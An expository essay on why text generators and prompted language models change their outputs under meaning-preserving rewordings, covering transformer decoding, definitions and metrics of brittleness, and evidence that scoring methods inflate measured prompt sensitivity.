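# Why text generators change their output when the input barely changes, and whether better representations of meaning would help

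## How a text generator works and where the complaint of brittleness came from

A text generator is a neural network that takes in one text and writes another, one small unit at a time. Translation systems, automatic summarisers and the large language models behind chat assistants are all text generators. People have long complained that these systems are brittle. If a user rewords a question, adds a stray space or misspells a word, the answer may change, even though anyone reading both versions would want the same answer. Researchers who work with prompted language models usually call this prompt sensitivity. A common explanation is that the models have learned the form of language but not its meaning, so the usual remedy is to give them a better encoding of what their input means.

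### From prompt to text

*Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024), a set of lecture slides, uses the example prompt "Thanks for all the". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, so this prompt probably becomes four tokens, while a rare or misspelt word is usually split into several. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training.

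*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes the remaining steps in a transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. The model adds information about each token's position and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, or blocks. Each block updates a token's vector with information from the tokens to its left, while a mask blocks information from those to its right. The updated vector is called the token's hidden state. After the last block, the hidden state of the final token ("the", in this case) contains information from the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that vector alone, so a rewording can affect the next token only by changing that vector.

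A final layer turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(token i) = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score j) over all tokens j)

In a made-up example with a vocabulary of only three words, "fish" scores 3.0, "help" 2.8 and "memories" 1.0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 51%, 42% and 7%.

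The generator then has to pick a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, here "fish". The University of Washington's 2026 lecture *Large Language Models* contrasts this with beam search, which keeps several partial texts going to approximate the most probable sequence as a whole. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "fish" would come up in about half the runs and "help" in about four out of ten. Greedy decoding should in principle return the same text each time, but sampling can return different texts for the same prompt, so a researcher who tests for brittleness by comparing two wordings has to know how much of the difference is due to chance.

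The model then appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again on "Thanks for all the fish", and so on until it produces a token that marks the end. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

When the output depends on an input c, such as a sentence to translate or a document to summarise, every factor is also conditioned on c. Training adjusts the network to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability over a large collection of texts, which makes the words that people actually wrote as probable as possible. Two inputs with the same meaning are just two values of c, and nothing in the formula requires them to get the same continuation. People tend to answer such inputs alike, so a model may well come to treat them alike, but it would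 have to learn this from the data.

Much of the research varies the prompt template, which is the fixed wording and layout around the part of the input that changes from case to case. "Question: … Answer:" and "Please answer the following: …" are both templates that can hold any question. Liu and Chu combined twelve templates from earlier work with 500 examples from each of their datasets and treated all twelve templates as equivalent in meaning. This design lets a researcher change the form of a request without changing the question.

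### What a feature representation is

A feature representation is any encoding of the input from which a model computes its output. The token vectors and hidden states just described are feature representations that the network learned. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) explains their appeal using recurrent networks, which preceded transformers and process text one word at a time. Such a network maps the words so far into a space with relatively few dimensions, where similar sequences share a representation. A model that only counts exact word sequences treats "a grey cat" and "a gray cat" as unrelated, so examples of one do not help it with the other. In a learned space the two can lie close together, so what the network learns about one also applies to the other. But training also determines what counts as similar, and the network may place texts close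 together because they share words or a topic rather than a meaning.

People can also design the features by hand. *Generating High-Quality Surface Realizations Using Data Augmentation and Factored Sequence Models* (Elder, 2018) describes models that reconstruct a sentence from its shuffled words. Each word is given in its dictionary form, along with its part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words. These models came first on every measure in the English part of a 2018 competition on this task.

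People might expect features to reduce brittleness because an encoding of this kind can ignore changes in word order. "Yesterday Ann called Ben" and "Ann called Ben yesterday" contain the same words in the same grammatical relations. A generator that worked only from that unordered set of features could not tell the two sentences apart, so the change in word order could not alter its output. "Ben called Ann yesterday" would still look different, because Ann and Ben have traded roles. If the encoding left out grammatical relations and kept only dictionary forms and parts of speech, all three sentences would look the same. The encoding would be even more stable, but it would no longer record who called whom, so the quality of a feature representation is limited by what it leaves out.

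Hand-designed features are the older approach. According to Gârbacea and Mei, generation systems long relied on rules, or on shallow models with very many features, few of which applied to any one text, until networks with dense learned vectors outperformed them. The field then settled on letting networks learn their own representations, and the proposals for better ones partly reopen that question.

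### How two complaints became one

In June 2018 researchers met at NAACL, a major conference on computational linguistics, to discuss why language systems that did well on benchmarks failed so easily elsewhere. *Workshop on New Forms of Generalization* (2018), the announcement for the meeting, reports that the organisers kept finding their own models "brittle". Its main example was a public demo of textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given "John killed Mary" and "Mary killed John", the demo reported entailment with 92% confidence. This is the opposite of prompt sensitivity, because the system treated the two sentences as though the meaning had not changed when it had. The demo was also not a text generator, since it only labelled pairs of sentences.

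Yejin Choi's workshop talk, *Why NLU doesn't generalize to NLG*, dealt with generators. (NLU and NLG stand for natural language understanding and generation.) She observed that recent progress in generation owed little to better tools for analysing language. Networks that went straight from input to output had done better than pipelines of separate components, and they worked extremely well for translation and image captioning. She then showed a slide saying that neural generation "can be brittle (no adversary necessary)", with a hotel review as an example. A recurrent network trained on about 350 million words of TripAdvisor text had written the review using beam search. The review recommends the hotel to anyone who wants to be "in the heart of the action", repeats the phrase, tells the same reader that "this is not the place for you", and then recommends the hotel again to people who want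 to be in the middle of the action.

Choi marked repetition, contradiction and blandness in the passage and traced them to two limitations. Language models, she said, were "passive learners", which read but never practised writing, and "surface learners", which lacked a model of the world and of the hidden process that produces language. She speculated that more depth, data and computing power would not be enough to make them robust.

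One of her remedies used additional networks to score candidate sentences for style, relevance, repetition and entailment. The scores guided the generator's choice of words but didn't change how it encoded its input. The other remedy was much closer to a representation of meaning. It was a network that tracked what a recipe does to its ingredients, so that after "fry tofu in the pan" it would record that the tofu was in the pan and hot.

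The hotel review shows a generator failing on a single prompt, so it can't show whether rewording the prompt would have changed the output. A generator that wrote the same self-contradicting review for every paraphrase of a request would be brittle in Choi's sense, but it would not be sensitive to the prompt's wording. A generator could also be sensitive to wording without being brittle in her sense, if it gave a fluent, coherent answer to each paraphrase but a different verdict on the hotel every time. Choi had a separate slide on systems that were not robust to unfamiliar or adversarial examples, which is closer to prompt sensitivity, but she used the word "brittle" for the hotel review.

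Ana Marasović brought the two ideas together in her 2018 report on the workshop, *NLP’s generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it*, published in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. She opened by asking whether high benchmark scores meant that machines truly understood language. She answered that they did not, because the best systems were "both brittle and spurious", meaning that they failed when someone modified a text but kept its meaning, and that they memorised quirks of their training data. She also recounted Choi's talk, including the hotel review and the term "surface learners". The article therefore presented failure under rewording as evidence against understanding and gave an account of what the models were missing.

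The evidence behind that opening applies less to generators than it seems to. Marasović cited three studies for brittleness, and only one of them, on misspelt input to translation systems, tested a model that writes text. Another tested reading-comprehension systems, which pick out a span from a given paragraph, and the third tested a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. Her best example of spurious learning was also a classifier. It correctly judged more than half of the examples in some entailment datasets without being given the first sentence of each pair, and it's hard to see how it could have done so except through surface cues in the second. This is good evidence that a model can score well while ignoring meaning, but it doesn't show whether a generator that changes its answer after a rewording does so for the same reason.

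In a 2020 survey, Gârbacea and Mei wrote that neural generators often fail to show they have learned more than "shallow patterns", and that they are brittle under slight changes in the data or the task specification. They called this lack of generalization "directly tied" to an inability to understand language, but did not test the claim. In *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (2022), they returned to the symptoms Choi had described. They wrote that free generation leaves the model to capture complex semantic and structural features by itself, which often makes the output repetitive or contradictory.

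People still make the combined complaint. *The Illusion of Replacement* (August 2026) lists evidence that language models respond to superficial properties of a prompt, such as the order of its worked examples. It also cites an experiment by Webson and Pavlick in which models learned effectively from prompts with misleading content, and concludes that what a prompt means is not reliably coupled to what the model computes. These are again opposite faults. In the first case the output changes when it should stay the same, and in the second the model performs well even though the instruction is wrong. One underlying weakness might produce both, but that would have to be shown.

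The symptoms Choi described are now dated, and few people who use a current chat assistant will have seen it write a paragraph like the hotel review. But in 2026 Liu and Chu still describe large language models as sensitive to minor changes of wording, template and spelling. If they are right, fluency has improved enormously while this sensitivity has remained, which is another reason to separate the two senses of "brittle".

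The complaint of brittleness combines three claims. The first is that generators are brittle, meaning that their output changes in meaning or correctness when the input changes only in form. This is disputed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. The second claim is that generators are brittle because they lack deep semantics, a grasp of what a text says and implies. This could be false even if the brittleness is real, since a model might represent the meaning of a question correctly and its scores might still shift with the layout around the question. The third claim is that a better feature representation would fix the problem. This depends less on the second claim than its advocates tend to assume, because an encoding that gives every paraphrase the same features would stabilize the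 output whatever had caused it to vary, provided it did not also give the same features to sentences that mean different things.

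## What counts as a minor variation and what counts as brittleness

Whether generators are brittle depends on which changes to an input ought to make no difference, and on how far the output must move before the change matters. A workable definition starts with an input x and a set of meaning-preserving variants. These are changes of surface form (spelling, word choice, word order or layout) after which a competent reader would want the same response. Let D(x, x′) be the average distance in meaning between an output for x and an output for a variant x′, on a scale from 0 for the same meaning to 1. D(x, x) is then the average distance between two separate runs on x itself. Brittleness is whatever the variants add to that:

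average brittleness at x = (mean of D(x, x′) over the variants) − D(x, x)

worst-case brittleness at x = (largest D(x, x′) over the variants) − D(x, x)

The average across phrasings describes what a typical user will experience. The worst case matters more to a hospital, where one unlucky phrasing can do harm. It is also harder to estimate, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

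### Separating rewording from chance

Suppose a traveller asks a model whether a hotel suits families, and the model answers yes in 80% of runs and no in the rest. Two runs of this prompt will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If a reworded question gets a yes in only 30% of runs, answers to the two wordings will disagree 62% of the time, so brittleness is 0.62 − 0.32 = 0.30. If the reworded question also got a yes in 80% of runs, answers to the two wordings would still disagree 32% of the time, but brittleness would be zero. Someone who asked each question once and got a yes and then a no couldn't tell which case they were in.

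Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this comparison into a significance test. They sample the same number of answers to the original prompt and to the variant. They then compute one set of similarities among the original prompt's answers and another between those answers and the variant's. They measure how much the two sets differ, then repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two arbitrary groups and redo the calculation. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the change of prompt probably had an effect.

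Their statistic and the simple subtraction above can both miss a real change. For example, the model might answer yes to the original question in half of the runs and yes to the variant in every run. Answers to the two prompts would then disagree half the time, but so would two answers to the original, so the difference would be zero even though the model's behaviour had changed. Subtracting the average of the two prompts' own run-to-run distances fixes this, and gives 0.25 in the example.

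Greedy decoding is a solution that takes less computation, since it should make D(x, x) zero. Sadrieh (2026) uses it for this reason in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the two sources of variation separately. It takes the standard deviation of a model's responses over ten random seeds with one wording, and then over thirty wordings at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from sampling. But greedy decoding only shows the model's top choice. If a rewording moves the probability of yes from 51% to 49%, the greedy answer flips while sampled answers hardly change, so researchers should say which kind of output they used for the brittleness score.

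Many studies run each prompt only once. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) does this, so it treats its estimate as an upper bound on the effect of wording. The true effect can be well below that bound. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) attributes about 34% of the variance in output quantity to repeated sampling and only about 4% to the prompt.

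### Measuring distance in meaning

Rauba and colleagues give the example of two treatment recommendations, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Both give a patient the same advice. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" share far more of their wording but have opposite meanings. A distance based on shared words would wrongly treat the second pair as closer in meaning than the first. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains a related problem with token probabilities, which mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

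One way to compare meanings is mutual entailment, which treats two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses an automatic procedure to judge this. The procedure is slightly lenient, so answer A can match B, and B can match C, when A doesn't match C. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that mutual entailment is too strict and separates answers with only minor differences. For example, "The hotel has a heated pool" entails "The hotel has a pool" but not the reverse, and whether that difference should count depends on whether anyone asked if the pool was heated.

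Embedding similarity gives a matter of degree instead. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the answers are. Rauba and colleagues use this method and assume that these distances follow human judgements of similarity. Opposites may break the assumption. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, point out that words like "good" and "bad" often lie close together in embedding spaces, which reflect the contexts that words occur in. They were writing about vectors for single words, and vectors for whole sentences may do better, but I would want to see a check on negated answers before trusting one. <br>

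*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that both kinds of method agreed with a human annotator's grouping of the same answers on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs. An error rate of roughly 10% to 20% could hide a small amount of brittleness. Subtracting D(x, x) helps here too, because a method that wrongly separates two paraphrased answers will also do so when it compares repeated runs on the same prompt.

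Researchers can also ask people or another model to judge the outputs. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to score open-ended answers for quality, but two answers can earn the same score while recommending different hotels. Marking answers right or wrong also loses information. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) notes that accuracy can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer after every rewording.

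### Which variants preserve meaning

A model that replied "yes" to every prompt would have no brittleness, but it would be insensitive to meaning. A low brittleness score is therefore reassuring only if the output changes when the meaning of the question changes. The same distance can test this. If an input z calls for a different answer than x does, D(x, z) − D(x, x) should be large, and the answer to z should be correct.

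The opposite mistake is to call a model brittle when a supposed paraphrase has changed the question. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) define variants as prompts that express the same information need and are similar enough to the original. One of their examples changes "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" to "At which geographical location". The model's answer then referred to the confluence in Sudan, and they counted it as wrong because they expected Khartoum. But a confluence is a geographical location, and the new wording no longer asks for a city. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaces medical terms with supposed synonyms. Changing "fever" to "pyrexia" keeps the meaning, but changing "auscultation" to "stethoscope" replaces an examination with the instrument used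 in it.

Some researchers set stricter conditions. Romanou and colleagues accept a variant only if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and keeps everything a reader needs to reach it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also holds the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method constant. Under that rule, several variants in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) would not qualify as minor, since one adds three worked examples and another tells the model to think step by step. These changes give the model more information or more room to reason, so there is no reason to expect the same performance.

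Even careful conditions for what counts as a minor variation leave hard cases. "Few guests liked the breakfast" and "A few guests liked the breakfast" differ by one word, but "few" makes the sentence a complaint and "a few" makes it mild praise. A model that summarises reviews should respond to the difference. An experiment that deleted articles at random and treated the deletions as harmless noise would wrongly count that response as brittleness.

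Turning an active sentence into a passive one usually preserves its meaning, but not always. "Everyone in this office speaks two languages" can be true if each person speaks a different pair, while "Two languages are spoken by everyone in this office" suggests the same two. Alkaeed also treats "It was the nurse who administered the drug" as a harmless variant of "The nurse administered the drug". It is harmless when the question is who gave the drug, but the longer version sounds like a correction of someone who thought a doctor did it, and a good translation would keep that emphasis.

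Readers can easily correct Alkaeed's example "diabetees", because it could hardly be any other word. A typo in a name is riskier. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine and hydralazine lowers blood pressure, so a spelling halfway between them leaves the reader unsure which drug the writer meant. The best response may then be to ask, although a model that ignored the typo would appear stable. A misspelt name is a meaning-preserving variant only if the context makes clear which name was meant.

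"Could you please tell me when breakfast starts?" literally asks about ability, but anyone who writes it wants the same information as someone who writes "Tell me when breakfast starts". The test for a minor variation therefore has to be whether the user wants the same response, not whether the sentences have the same literal meaning. A polite question may reasonably get a warmer reply, and *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, reports that more colloquial prompts changed the style of answers but rarely the facts. The distance should ignore tone unless the user cares about it.

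When prompts differ in dialect, it matters who counts as a competent reader. In many varieties of English, "I ain't got no allergies" means that the speaker has none, and a model that took the two negatives to cancel out would have misunderstood. But dialect can also carry information. "Pants" are underwear in Britain and trousers in America, so if a question about what to pack mentions pants, the spelling "colour" or "color" elsewhere in the prompt is a legitimate clue to which is meant.

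No edit preserves meaning for every task, so researchers have to choose variants for an input and a request together. For example, correcting the spelling in "I recieved your letter" changes nothing if the user asks how to reply to it, but makes the question unanswerable if the user asks which word is misspelt. Sadrieh checked templates in this way and removed those that changed a dataset's task and those that no model could answer correctly without knowing the dataset's own labels.

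### Small edits and semantic robustness

Much of the earlier work on robustness avoided these judgements by limiting the size of the edit. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trace this approach to image recognition. A model f is robust at an input x, in this sense, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a small distance ε of x. For text, x is the list of word vectors, and most of the points around it don't correspond to real words. When restricted to real words, the test checks whether the output stays the same when words are swapped for others with nearby vectors.

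Such swaps can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but not into "an enjoyable thriller". If "bad" is one of the neighbours of "good", the test also wrongly rewards a model for treating the two words alike. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) add in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* that small changes to the vectors may not preserve grammar either. In their own tests of grammatical knowledge, they replaced words with synonyms of the same part of speech. One of these substitutions, "because" for "as", fits the grammar but would change the meaning wherever "as" meant "while".

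La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness as a replacement. It starts with a linguistic rule, such as paraphrase or negation, that rewrites a text into new examples of the same task. If p is the model's performance on the task and p′ its performance on a rewritten text, the model is semantically robust to that rule when

average of p′ over the rewritten texts ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small tolerance. The rule may change the right answer. For a classifier of film reviews, negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", and the classifier passes only if its verdict changes too. Semantic robustness can therefore detect insensitivity to meaning as well as brittleness, which robustness to small edits cannot do.

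However, it requires a known right answer, and it was developed mainly for classifiers, with only a sketch of how it might extend to answering questions. The average also allows considerable instability. A model with 80% accuracy can get one in five rewrites of every text wrong and still pass, even with no tolerance.

### What the common measures detect

Averages can hide even more when researchers compare whole templates. Suppose three templates each answer two of four questions correctly:

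| | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Question 2 | right | right | wrong |
| Question 3 | wrong | right | right |
| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | right |

Every template has an accuracy of 50%, yet every question changes between right and wrong. Two common measures use only the accuracies. If a(t) is the accuracy of template t, ā the mean accuracy and k the number of templates, then

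spread = largest a(t) − smallest a(t)

standard deviation across prompts = √[(1/k) · sum of (a(t) − ā)² over the templates]

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) uses the spread across prompt formats that a formal grammar defines as equivalent. In the example, both measures are zero, and so is the global variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

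Local variance reverses the order of the calculation. It takes the variance of each question's scores across the templates, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and then averages over the questions. Each question here has one template that disagrees with the other two, so its variance is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, or about 0.22, the highest value possible with three templates.

If template A answered all four questions correctly and B and C answered none, the local variance would still be 2/9, but the global variance would also be 2/9 and the spread would be 100 percentage points. A user could then solve the problem by choosing template A. In the original example no choice of template helps, because the best wording differs from question to question.

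Sadrieh measures this difference with spans. The local span is the gap between the best and worst score for each question, averaged over the questions, and the global span is the spread. The global span can never exceed the local one, since the gap between two templates' averages is an average of their gaps on single questions, and none of those can be larger than that question's own best-to-worst gap. Sadrieh then calculates

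interaction fraction = 1 − (global span / local span)

This is 1 in the original example and 0 when template A is always best.

Questions that the model always gets wrong distort local variance, because they count as perfectly stable. Adding one such question to the example would lower the local variance from 0.22 to 0.18, though the model would be no steadier on the other four. Sadrieh therefore also reports a conditional local variance, which includes only questions that the model answers correctly under at least one template.

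PromptSensiScore, the measure that Zhuo and colleagues introduced, works at the same level. For each question it averages the absolute difference in score over all pairs of prompts, and then it averages over the questions:

PromptSensiScore = mean over questions of [mean over pairs (i, j) of |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)|]

Here Y(p) is the score under prompt p. In the example, two of the three pairs of prompts disagree on every question, so the result is 0.67. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as robust below 0.1. Romanou and colleagues instead divide the local variance by the total variance of all the scores, which is 0.25 in the example. By their measure, 89% of the variation comes from the prompts and 11% from differences in question difficulty.

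All of these measures need scores. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a measure for classification that needs no right answers. They average the model's probability for each possible answer y over many rephrasings of the prompt, which gives p(y|x), and take the entropy of the result. With C possible answers,

sensitivity = −[sum of p(y|x) · ln p(y|x) over the answers] / ln C

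Sensitivity is 0 if every rephrasing gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. If the four questions in the example were yes-or-no questions, each would have a sensitivity of 0.92. But a model that was equally likely to answer yes or no to every rephrasing would score 1, even though the wording had no effect on it. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this problem by setting the temperature to zero. With sampling, they would need to subtract the average entropy of the answers to a single prompt, just as the definition of brittleness subtracts the distance between repeated runs.

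Their second measure, consistency, compares two inputs x and x′ that have the same correct answer:

consistency = 1 − ½ · [sum of |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)| over the answers]

They interpret high consistency, when sensitivity is above zero, as a sign that rephrasings cause similar mistakes across inputs. That doesn't follow, because averaging over the rephrasings removes the record of which template produced which answer. If the correct answer to all four questions were yes, questions 1 and 4 would have a perfect consistency of 1 because each gets a yes from one template in three, even though that yes comes from template A for question 1 and template C for question 4.

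POSIX, the index from Chatterjee and colleagues, also covers open-ended text. It takes N prompts with the same intent and the response yⱼ that the model gives to each prompt xⱼ, and measures how much the probability of that response changes under every other prompt:

POSIX for one set of prompts = [1 / (N(N − 1))] · sum over i and j of (1/Lⱼ) · |ln(P(yⱼ|xᵢ) / P(yⱼ|xⱼ))|

Dividing by Lⱼ, the number of tokens in the response, keeps long answers from scoring higher just for being long. The score for a dataset is the average over its sets of prompts. If a ten-token answer has a probability of 2% under its own prompt and 0.5% under a paraphrase, the probability falls by a factor of four, and the pair adds (ln 4) / 10, or about 0.14, to the sum.

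The index can show a shift in the model's confidence before any answer changes, but calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities. It also doesn't measure how much responses differ in meaning. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that it can be high when two responses say the same thing in different words, or even when they are identical. A model that switched between the two radiation recommendations could therefore have a high POSIX score even if every patient got the same advice.

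## How much outputs change, and how much of the change comes from scoring

The earliest measurements of brittleness in text generators come from machine translation. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) found that scrambled letters and real spelling mistakes both seriously damaged translations. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Lee and colleagues, 2018) found that inserting an extra token into a sentence could yield a translation unrelated to it. A human translator would cope with a typo or a stray word, but these systems had learned mostly from clean text, so the results left open whether small changes that kept a sentence correct would also damage its translation.

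In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) made trivial edits to source sentences, keeping them grammatical and meaningful, and checked the translations for unexpected changes. These appeared in 26% of the edited sentences with recurrent networks and 19% with Transformers. Only the worst of these changes were mistranslations, so the share of edits that changed the translation's meaning was presumably lower.

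Studies of prompted language models reported larger changes. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi and colleagues, found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent prompt formats for Llama-2-13B. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the wording that a model handles worst. According to Alkaeed's summary of their results, even strong models in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families did much worse on their worst prompts, and it was often hard to predict which prompts those would be.

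In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) trained models on different types of paraphrase and used them to reword instructions. Scores rose by an average of 6.4% for writing titles, 6.3% for writing summaries and 6.0% for completing texts. Wahle was looking for better instructions, though, so these gains don't show how an accidental rewording would affect scores.

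All such scores depend on a procedure that turns a model's output into a number. If that procedure is sensitive to the form of the output, a template that only changes how a model phrases its answers will seem to change how many questions it can answer.

### Scoring rules that penalise form

Hua and colleagues argue that scoring methods contributed to the measured change in much of the literature. They blame several procedures, including log-likelihood scoring, which is common in multiple-choice tests. Researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option as a continuation of the prompt and count the most probable option as its choice, so the model never writes an answer.

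Scoring can go wrong when it compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. One of the twelve multiple-choice templates in the study asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format will put most of its probability for the first word on "I", and the small probabilities left for the bare letters may poorly predict the option it would have named a few words later.

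For free-form answers, a common shortcut is to count shared words. Hua and colleagues used it for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The usual formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference that occur in the model's answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is also 0.5, although the answer is correct. Some of the NarrativeQA templates are written in the style of a game show or a hard-boiled detective story, so they may well change the style of the answers.

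To measure the effect of scoring, Hua and colleagues tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks with twelve templates each, and greedy decoding. They scored answers automatically where a method existed, although for multiple choice they could do this only with the four open models. They also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge every answer, giving it the question and the correct answer and asking whether the model's answer matched the correct one in meaning.

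The contrast is clearest on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so under the worst template, a model that could answer most of the questions scored no better than chance.

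Hua and colleagues also state that the judged accuracies varied by 0.17, which can't be right. With twelve templates, a range of 0.17 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.17/√24, or about 0.035, which is seven times the deviation in their table of results. That minimum occurs when one template is at each end of the range and the other ten are exactly in the middle. The table is more reliable, since it gives nearly the same deviation when GPT-4o-mini does the judging. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the error may be a misplaced decimal point.

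The judge also reduced variation for older models, so improvements in newer models don't fully explain the low variation. The standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.039 to 0.010 for the first version of Mistral-7B. The results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, also support the objection well, because they don't depend on a model judge. MATH's automatic scorer simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and its scores varied about as little between templates as the judge's did.

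In the multiple-choice tests, however, switching to the judge makes the scoring more tolerant and also has the model write its answer. The drop in variation therefore doesn't prove that the probabilities behind the answers were stable. This matters for explaining brittleness but hardly matters in practice, because people who use a chat assistant see only what it writes.

The judge also made rankings of models more consistent. Hua and colleagues report that labeling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the order of four open models on ARC-Challenge. To measure this instability, they calculated the rank correlation between every pair of templates, which is 1 if the models come in the same order under both and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table below gives the averages and the results from human annotators for one model per benchmark.

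| Benchmark | Rank correlation, automatic scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the first three rows are for the four open models only. Even with the judge, the correlation on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is only 0.50. It rises to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, presumably because they are easy to tell apart from the smaller open ones. Someone choosing between small models of similar ability could still pick a different one if the template changed.

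### Correctness question by question

A small standard deviation across templates can hide changes in individual answers, so the human annotations are a useful further test. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues took 50 questions and one model's answers to them under all twelve templates, using Gemma-2 for the three multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini for the rest. Three students marked each answer right or wrong, and the majority decided.

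Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, which Hua and colleagues read as evidence that templates have minimal impact. For the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues recommend more tolerant scoring, but overly strict scoring cannot explain these differences, because people marked the answers.

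These percentages count a question as unstable even if eleven templates agree and one doesn't. A more typical figure is the chance that two randomly chosen templates disagree, and it follows from another of their statistics, Fleiss' kappa. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the agreement is between templates, over whether the model's answer to a question is right. If p is the overall share of right answers, two templates would disagree by chance on 2p(1 − p) of the questions, so

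share of questions on which two templates disagree = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

The second factor cannot exceed one half. Hua and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for all the annotated questions together, so two templates disagree on at most about 9% of them. For GPQA Diamond, with a kappa of 0.67, the limit is about 16%. On ARC-Challenge, the templates disagree on about 4% of the questions if Gemma-2 answered about 90% of the sample correctly, as it did on the whole benchmark.

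When answers are marked right or wrong, this share equals PromptSensiScore, and 9% is just under 0.1, the level below which Zhuo and colleagues generally call a model robust. Rewording the instructions once therefore usually doesn't change whether the answer is right, but trying a dozen versions will change that for a fair number of questions.

### When the format is part of the answer

A tolerant scorer can also miss real failures. In an example from Alkaeed's healthcare study, the model is given a description of a 72-year-old smoker and must return the most likely diagnosis in JSON, a structured data format, with fields labelled "answer" and "explanation". After a change of vocabulary in the prompt, the model still diagnoses chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but it labels the fields "My answer is" and "In this status". A doctor could easily use this reply, but a hospital program that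 looks for a field called "answer" would find nothing. The judging prompt that Hua and colleagues show checks only whether the final answer matches, so the reply would be marked correct. Whether the change of format is an artefact of scoring therefore depends on whether a person or a program has to read the output.

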